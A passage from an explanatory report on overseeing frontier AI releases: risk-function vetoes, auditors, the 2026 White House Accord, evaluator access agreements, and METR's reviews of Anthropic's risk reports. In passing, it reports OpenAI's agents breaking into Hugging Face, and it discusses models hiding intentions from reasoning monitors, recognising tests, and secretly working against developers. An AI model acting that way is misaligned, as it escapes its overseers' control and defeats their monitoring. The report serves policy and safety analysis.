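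The function also needs its own sources of information. Schuett notes a common criticism of the three lines model, that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. Under this design, risk staff could use the model from early in training, read the raw test logs, question anyone who ran a test, and repeat tests on their own computing budget. Some would sit with the training team every day but report to the head of risk. Before each important test, testers and assessors would write down what counts as a pass, so that nobody could change the standard after seeing the result.

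The company would need the function's consent for a short, published list of decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The list should also include the first internal use of a new model, which is one of Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints. It should leave out minor updates, because approving them all would leave the function little time to examine each decision.

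If the risk function gave no decision, that would count as a refusal. The board would decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and the function would judge whether the evidence shows that a model stays within that limit. Only the board could override a refusal, by a two-thirds vote after hearing both sides, and the chief executive would have no vote. The board could also weigh the benefits of a launch.

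Before the launch, the directors would have to complete a record of any override, including the evidence, the objection, the reasons for going ahead and the names of those who voted for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a public summary that names whoever overrode a warning but protects the people who raised it, so that junior staff can object safely. The company could keep dangerous details secret but would have to disclose that the record exists.

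### A disputed test before a launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 20 March. Its policy requires stronger biological safeguards if the model raises beginners' success rate at planning a dangerous laboratory procedure by 15 percentage points or more. In a trial, 34 of the 100 volunteers who used the model succeeded, compared with 22 of the 100 who had only a search engine. The gain is 12 points, so the model is below the threshold.

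However, the servers crashed during six of the sessions with the model, and the testers counted all six sessions as failures. A risk analyst who reads the logs thinks those volunteers were about to succeed. Counting them as successes would raise the gain to 18 points. Even without this dispute, a trial of this size has a margin of error of about 12 points. A larger trial would take four weeks, and missing the launch date would cost about $40 million in sales.

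Under an advisory arrangement, the analyst writes a memo to the head of safety, who reports to the same executive as the product team. The chief executive receives the summary "below threshold, some interrupted sessions", asks whether anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, learns that nobody has, and launches it on 20 March. Everyone has followed the procedure, and the directors read about the interrupted sessions in their next quarterly papers.

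With the design above, the head of risk refuses consent on 10 March because the trial doesn't show that the gain is below 15 points. The head of risk says the company can either run the larger trial first or launch on time with filters that block questions about laboratory biology. The chief executive expects the filters to drive away research customers and asks the board to override the refusal. Four of the seven voting directors agree, one short of the two thirds needed. The company launches on 20 March with the filters and loses $6 million in research sales over the next month. The larger trial, with 400 volunteers, then shows a gain of only 5 points, and the company removes the filters.

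The refusal turned out to be unnecessary and cost $6 million. It was still reasonable on 10 March, when the true gain could easily have been 18 points, and the yearly reviewers should judge it on that basis. Under mandatory escalation, the same four votes would have let the company launch without the filters. Under a joint-signature rule, the outcome would have depended on whether the chief executive could replace the co-signatory in ten days.

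The veto had most of its effect before the directors voted. Once the original plan was blocked, the filters became a serious option, although any adviser could have suggested them. A low number of vetoes is therefore weak evidence of whether a risk function matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

### When the chief executive controls the budget

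A chief executive who can't dismiss the head of risk can still weaken the risk function by withholding staff, computing power or time. Assessors given only three days before a launch, for example, may find nothing wrong because they couldn't test the model properly. They could still veto the launch, but would have little evidence to justify doing so.

Proponents would have the board committee set the risk team's budget several years ahead, including a share of the company's computing power. NASA similarly requires a separate budget for the teams that check software on which astronauts' lives depend. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice (*Safety & Security Chapter*) already promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible for risk. But the code asks only for "appropriate" resources,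 which leaves the company much discretion. Rosenbacke and colleagues would remove the company's control over the team's funding by paying the team from a pool to which all participating developers contribute.

The rule that silence counts as refusal also discourages a chief executive from cutting the assessors' staff, because a launch can't happen until they finish and a smaller team would take longer. If the head of risk instead had to object by a deadline, an underfunded team would miss it and the launch would go ahead.

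Outsiders could also watch for signs that a company is cutting review time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. If reviews shrank from eight weeks to two while models became more capable, outsiders could ask the company why. The researchers warn against treating the figures as a safety score, since a review's length doesn't establish its quality.

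All these replies depend on the board. Directors may own shares themselves, owe their seats to a founder, or rely on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company. A board that creates a risk function can also abolish it. Hastings-Woodhouse would avoid this by having Congress establish the board's powers, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract but think the arrangement needs a law to last. Without a law, a chief executive who has the directors' support can still launch, though the design would make the directors vote and give their reasons in writing.

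## The case for auditors, outside evaluators and government approval

Even a risk function with a veto depends on a well-informed board. Some people would therefore leave the launch decision with the company but have independent reviewers check whether the board is told the truth. Others doubt that any internal arrangement will withstand commercial pressure and want the government to make the final decision.

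### Internal auditors

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on managers who may tell them what they want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) therefore proposes internal auditors who report directly to the board. The chief audit executive would tell the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer.

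The auditors could ask why the company ran some tests and skipped others, sit in on discussions of the results, and challenge interpretations that favour a launch. They could try to predict later test results from the first few, to see how much a test reveals beyond what it directly measures. They could also attend meetings, interview people and read documents to learn whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or only complete the required steps. Staff could bring them concerns in confidence. In the earlier example, only seven of the testers' 20 doubts reached the chief executive. An auditor who compared the test logs with the summary would have a good chance of finding the other 13.

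An auditor can't stop a launch, but a finding can delay one if the board takes it up. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that repeating the work could have taken further weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, citing Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Everyone could see Bard's mistakes, but a model might help someone plan an attack without anyone noticing, and its developer might lose nothing for years. Self-interest therefore gives a company less reason to look for that kind of flaw.

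Schuett concedes that audits slow people down and annoy them, that senior managers find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. He sees these problems as reasons to set up internal audit carefully and add outside auditors, and he still expects regulation to be necessary eventually. Studies of other companies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence offers only modest support for internal audit at frontier developers, because well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors, and Schuett found no study of internal audit at a frontier developer.

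Accurate information also doesn't help directors who can't act on it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, and its members reportedly felt he had withheld important information from them. After protests inside and outside the company, Altman returned and several directors left. Schuett doesn't claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices, including what to audit. Auditors can examine the model, for example by checking whether the danger tests reflect what it can do; the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls; or governance, including who approves a release and who can override an objection. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, delay releases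 and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the protections. Governance audits are cheaper, cause less delay and stay valid for longer.

A governance audit could establish whether an assessor's objection reached the person who decided, but not whether the objection was right. A board that commissioned only this cheaper kind of audit could therefore have a thorough record of a bad decision without learning that it was bad. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases roughly 110 days apart, so a yearly audit could arrive after three launches. They discuss quicker reviews and continuous checks as alternatives, and favour an employed chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Employees could then handle the most sensitive information, while the outsiders would make the findings more credible.

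Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice have already accepted a version of this duty. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code's eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose to use its own auditors or an outside firm.

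### How much an outside audit can establish

When a company says outsiders have audited its model, the auditors may have run a few tests on the finished product or spent months reading internal records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to make this difference visible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge only a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

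The proposal recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 in the near term for the leading ones. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, so a board that suspects its executives of hiding results can't find out for certain by hiring an audit firm. An audit can still catch honest mistakes and make deception harder and riskier.

Audit findings can also go out of date quickly, because a company may change a model, or the software around it, within days of an auditor approving both. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching a list of assumptions to each finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when one of them no longer holds. Boards would receive the full report, and the public might get a summary. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the plan. All three organizations assess AI models and would probably get more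 work if developers adopted the plan.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, the two-page agreement is voluntary and has four layers:

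1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

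None of the layers includes the power to delay or refuse a release. The closest is the committee's duty to "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A determined committee could treat an unsolved problem as grounds for holding a model back. But the duty doesn't require the company to fix the problem before launch, so executives could release the model and promise to fix the problem later.

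The second layer could still change a lot, because the leading developers' safety frameworks provide for little or no internal audit. A team that checks the controls and reports to a board committee would do much of what Schuett wants from internal auditors. Its independence is less certain, because the accord calls for companies to "empower" the team but doesn't protect it from the executives whose controls it checks.

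Companies also choose their outside auditors. The accord doesn't name a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, although the text states that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies set dates, which The Standard reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to have announced how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date. Auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have standards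 for them to check. They could use that month to press for demanding standards, or a company could write standards that describe what it already does.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have often had little time for their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, spending six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

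In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has largely kept the promise for one organisation. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can insist on redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. METR has since reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research,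 which the company had strong commercial reasons to keep quiet about.

Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. The company plans three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

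The negotiations show how much these rights depend on the company's goodwill. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. The concern about trade secrets has some basis, because facts about how a company trains its models can be both commercially valuable and essential for judging the risk.

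### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after the main training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Mowshowitz compares this work to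 a contractor's. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo Research has the most detailed agreement. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
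|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors, with a few exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
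| Publication | No veto over findings | Two reports; claims that rest on staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

The rules on redaction are fairly similar, but the rules on conversations are very different. An OpenAI engineer might mention to an Apollo assessor over lunch that colleagues had repeated a test until the model passed. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before pursuing the subject. Apollo can then publish the claim only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An engineer who knows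 these rules may decide not to mention the repeated tests.

The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, doubts that anyone would call this employee-level access. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work there, said the assessors have "deep access" to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

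Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither matches what Altman promised in September. Three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack consider the new terms a retreat. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, so they may well have a grievance, but they also know how the company works. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. Mowshowitz is more positive about the programme, since OpenAI chose credible partners and no law forced it to do so, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

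Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four initial assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results inform release decisions. METR can already publish findings about Anthropic's practices. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a role for these evaluators in approving launches, so their influence depends on how directors, governments and the public react to what they publish.

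### Choosing and paying the auditor

Developers choose who examines them and sometimes pay for the work. Anthropic is funding evaluations by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. An evaluator with that much at stake has reason to keep the relationship friendly. Anthropic says that in the long term, funding for evaluations should come from a pool or from governments.

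METR funds its own work and takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment therefore solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator may also be reluctant to embarrass friends.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on 18 September setting out minimum conditions for evaluators. Evaluators should not belong to frontier companies or answer to them, have other significant business with them, or accept rewards that depend on what they find. A fixed fee from the developer would meet the last condition, but the auditor would still want the developer to renew the contract. The accord has only six signatories, so losing one client could mean losing a sixth of that market.

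Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to weaken this incentive. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry. An accreditation programme would certify auditors. A separate non-profit would check their work and could withdraw accreditation from those who did it badly. The non-profit would be modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards.

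The risk of losing accreditation discourages auditors from being too lenient, but a developer can still choose the most lenient accredited firm. A public body could instead assign auditors, paying them from a fund that every developer pays into. The body would need to resist pressure from both the companies and the government, but auditors would no longer have to please a client to keep the work.

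Insurance would give another party a reason to want accurate risk assessments. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident could insist on an audit, choose the auditor and charge more to cover a risky model. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require frontier companies that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A law could go further and make insurance compulsory for every frontier developer.

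Compulsory insurance should work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. In the earlier example, a launch has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $100 million. The insurer would care a great deal about whether the chance was 1% or 2%, but not about whether the damage would be $10 billion or $2 trillion. Insurance could therefore improve estimates of how likely a disaster is while doing little to reflect how bad it would be.

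### A government power to block releases

Better audits still leave the final decision to people whose company gains from the launch. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the dangers of AI worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he thinks people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. On this view, even an honest and worried chief executive shouldn't decide how much risk the public has to accept.

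Amodei has asked for some of that power to move to the government. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he proposed compulsory testing of the most advanced models before release. The state would approve and inspect the public or private evaluators who did the testing. The government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, or automated research that could accelerate those dangers. He also wanted guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

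Amodei (2026) returned to legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether, when a model looks dangerous, its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei set out five principles as a minimum for any law and opposed broad preemption, meaning a federal law that would override the states' own rules. Mowshowitz is sceptical of the wider strategy. He considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate and worries that by racing to stay ahead the company pushes its rivals to race too.

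A company acting alone can't easily resist the argument from marginal risk, which holds that its launch would add little to the risk its competitors already create. A rule requiring every developer to meet the same standard would address this, because none would fall behind the others by waiting and a regulator could consider the total risk. The case for such a rule is weaker if a strong competitor operates beyond the government's reach.

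The effect of government review, like that of a risk officer's veto, depends heavily on whether a company can launch unless someone objects or must wait for approval. In Amodei's proposal, as InfoCom describes it, the government steps in when it finds a model unacceptable, whereas a company that wants to sell a new medicine usually has to wait for approval. If an agency that could do one thorough review a month received three models in the same month, a power to object might let two of them through with little scrutiny. A requirement for approval would make two companies wait, perhaps for no good reason. The agency would also have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

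Governments also have their own interests. The United States treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security and economic rivalry with China, so officials may want a launch as much as the company does. Closed procedures would make political pressure to approve a launch hard to detect. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the large AI companies met officials at the White House in August 2026 to discuss regulating frontier models, and that smaller developers objected when the government kept its rules private. An agency would be easier to hold to its standards if it published them and its reasons for each decision.

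A check before release also comes late for one of Amodei's four dangers, because a developer can use a new model to automate its own AI research for months before selling it. By then the model may have helped build a stronger successor. A release is also hard to reverse if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. To control these dangers, a government would need the power to stop internal use, and inspectors inside the company who could tell it when to act.

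## How accurate is the information that reaches decision-makers

Directors, regulators and chief executives depend on what assessors tell them about a model. Supporters of separation worry about distortion, meaning any gap, intended or not, between what the evidence supports and what the decision-maker hears. Independent assessors could reduce distortion, but executives who hear an accurate warning can still go ahead unless someone else has the power to stop the launch. The right remedy for a premature release therefore depends on whether the people who decided knew about the problem.

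The best public evidence is about Anthropic, because METR has repeatedly reviewed the company's risk assessments since October 2025 and published its findings. Companies that allow no outside review may well have worse problems.

### What assessors stand to gain

In early November 2026, Anthropic was planning a stock market listing that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The experts who draft its Risk Reports may own shares. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of the company's founders, and founders usually own large stakes.

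Suppose an assessor owns $4 million in company shares, and a warning would delay a model and lower the company's value by 1%. Giving the warning would cost the assessor $40,000. Few people would knowingly hide a catastrophe for that amount, but laboratory experiments on self-serving judgement suggest it could easily affect how they interpret an ambiguous result. A stock market listing strengthens the incentive, because a bad headline could lower the share price or delay when staff can sell.

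Owning shares doesn't always give people a reason to write reassuring reports, though. News that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research might alarm regulators but please investors. A company that misleads investors in its listing documents can also be sued, so it has a reason to disclose things there that it might leave out of a voluntary report.

People without shares still care about promotion and deadlines. A tester who asks for two more weeks before a launch delays many colleagues, perhaps including the manager who decides the tester's next promotion. Karnofsky described pressure from a rule that could force a pause, and that pressure doesn't depend on shares either.

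METR has less reason to please Anthropic, since it takes no money from AI companies. But the companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, partly for its own research and engineering, and they could withdraw both. Anthropic could also veto some of METR's reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic held such a veto over this short review of another part of the August report. It also says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed only minor wording and some methods after Anthropic's comments. METR has published plenty of criticism under these terms, so the veto can't have silenced it, though it may have softened some of the wording.

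### How an assessment drifts

An assessment can understate a risk even if everyone working on it is honest. In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. The model already scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in enough detail to show how it produced its result.

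The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer even if each had put the chance at 40%. The survey therefore couldn't distinguish a 40% chance, which most people would consider a serious warning, from a chance of zero.

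METR thinks the survey's wording could also have led employees to understate what the model could do. Anthropic told participants that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next level of protections, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 employees nevertheless gave more worrying answers. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but checking only the worrying answers introduces a bias. Suppose four people misread the question, two in each direction. Following up only with the two who gave alarming answers corrects their mistakes and leaves the two reassuring mistakes in place. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic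 pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic then wrote in its report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person was "clearly answering something different", but it had still counted the missing answer as a no. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review. It removed the issue from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, so the updated version records no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

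Anyone who relied on that sentence was slightly misinformed. The larger problem was Anthropic's confidence in the survey. Readers could learn about the five initial answers, because Anthropic disclosed them in the document it published with the model, but they couldn't have known about the missing one.

A company can also change the threshold as its models approach it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition was missing. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 system in October 2024 and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had originally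 promised.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updates the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. As Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the updated weapons threshold depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He finds that reasonable as the main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. Anthropic listed both changes near the start of the report, and the directors, who approve such changes, should have known about them. But a busy reader who sees "below the threshold" in two successive reports could still miss that the phrase's meaning had changed.

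### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has published four main reviews of Anthropic's assessments. Two concern sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and a March 2026 review covers a similar assessment of Opus 4.6. The other two, a May review and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), deal with automated research.

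| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | What METR accepted | What METR disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The risk is low; the evidence is generally clear; the redactions are justified | How far monitoring the model's written reasoning would reveal bad intentions |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | The conclusion; the evidence is generally clear | Whether the tests work on a model that recognises them as tests; the support for several smaller claims |
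| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | The conclusion; the presentation of evidence, once Anthropic corrects the missing answer | Whether the survey and the argument built on it justify the conclusion |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low, and the July models are below the early-warning threshold | Catastrophic risk from the July models was low | Whether those models were below the threshold; how the public report described the speed-up |

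METR accepted the overall risk rating every time, which is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic's staff routinely hide serious danger. METR mostly objected that Anthropic was more confident than its evidence justified.

The October 2025 review is the most favourable. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, answered its questions in writing and in interviews, and shared a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job includes looking for weaknesses in arguments like the report's. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the original 23. METR's criticism improved the report, although METR had no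 say over any launch.

The remaining dispute concerned how a model might hide its intentions. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning while carrying out a complex task. METR replied that a model might not need written reasoning to act on simple bad intentions. A person can dislike a colleague and act on it without thinking the words, and a model might similarly favour a harmful action without leaving a sign in the text that monitors read. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence.

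By March 2026, METR had also found minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, so there might be more that neither had found. METR said it would have been less confident in its final conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

In May, METR said it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. Months of use are good evidence about what a model can do, since many people would have tried to automate their work with it, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 2% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe would have about a 99.5% chance of getting through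 three months without doing so.

The evidence from public use did not yet exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. The chief executive and the RSO may have had better internal evidence than the survey. Anthropic gave METR some internal evidence that pointed towards low risk, but METR still needed outside evidence to agree that the risk was very low. On METR's account, the rating the decision-makers received later proved sound, but the case for it was weak. An independent assessor with a veto might therefore have refused consent in February, which would have turned out to be unnecessary.

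### The dispute over AI-driven acceleration

The November review is the most serious challenge to Anthropic's reporting. If AI speeds up AI research, each new model can help build the next one sooner, leaving less time to check either. So Anthropic set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have much stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor its own AI development closely. Crossing the threshold can also trigger the compulsory outside review. Anthropic therefore avoids some expensive and unwelcome work if it reports that its models haven't reached the threshold.

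In its August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold of a twofold speedup in progress. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was therefore literally true, but a director who read it might have imagined any figure from 1.2 upwards, and few would have guessed that the company's own data put the speedup almost exactly at the threshold.

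Anthropic's wording could also refer either to the total speed-up in progress or only to the part due to AI. The threshold concerns AI's contribution, but progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as new hires and better data. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) paraphrases the August claim as saying that AI assistance had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the total pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace, which is still below 2. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could reasonably have defended either measure.

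The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks in the year from October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3.

The evidence METR could publish is mostly a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic combines many tests into a single index, and METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for statistical noise in the trend. The range of 1.3 to 3 is wider because METR also has doubts about what the index measures.

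Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than its predecessors, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such a run gives a one-off jump in these scores. In the example, if 5 of the 19 points came from such a jump, the underlying rise would be 14 points a year and the speed-up 1.4. Rodriguez recounts that Ord also gets about 1.4 from the real data. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. METR also tried different statistical methods and left out various models, and almost always got a figure near 2.

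METR itself lists several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement in messier work. Progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave those estimates little weight because staff had answered with little effort. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

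### Understatement or real change

The August report covers the period up to 15 July, and METR's estimate runs into October. Anthropic was building better models throughout. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports when three unreleased models finished training. Model 2, which Anthropic also discussed in the August report, finished in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The August report could not have included scores for Models 3 and 4 because its assessment ended in mid-July.

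Anthropic's published speed-up figures also rose in this period, from at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the later one for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than 1.7 because METR included newer unreleased models. Most of the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 may therefore reflect new data, and it would be unfair to call the whole difference between the August wording and METR's October estimate a distortion.

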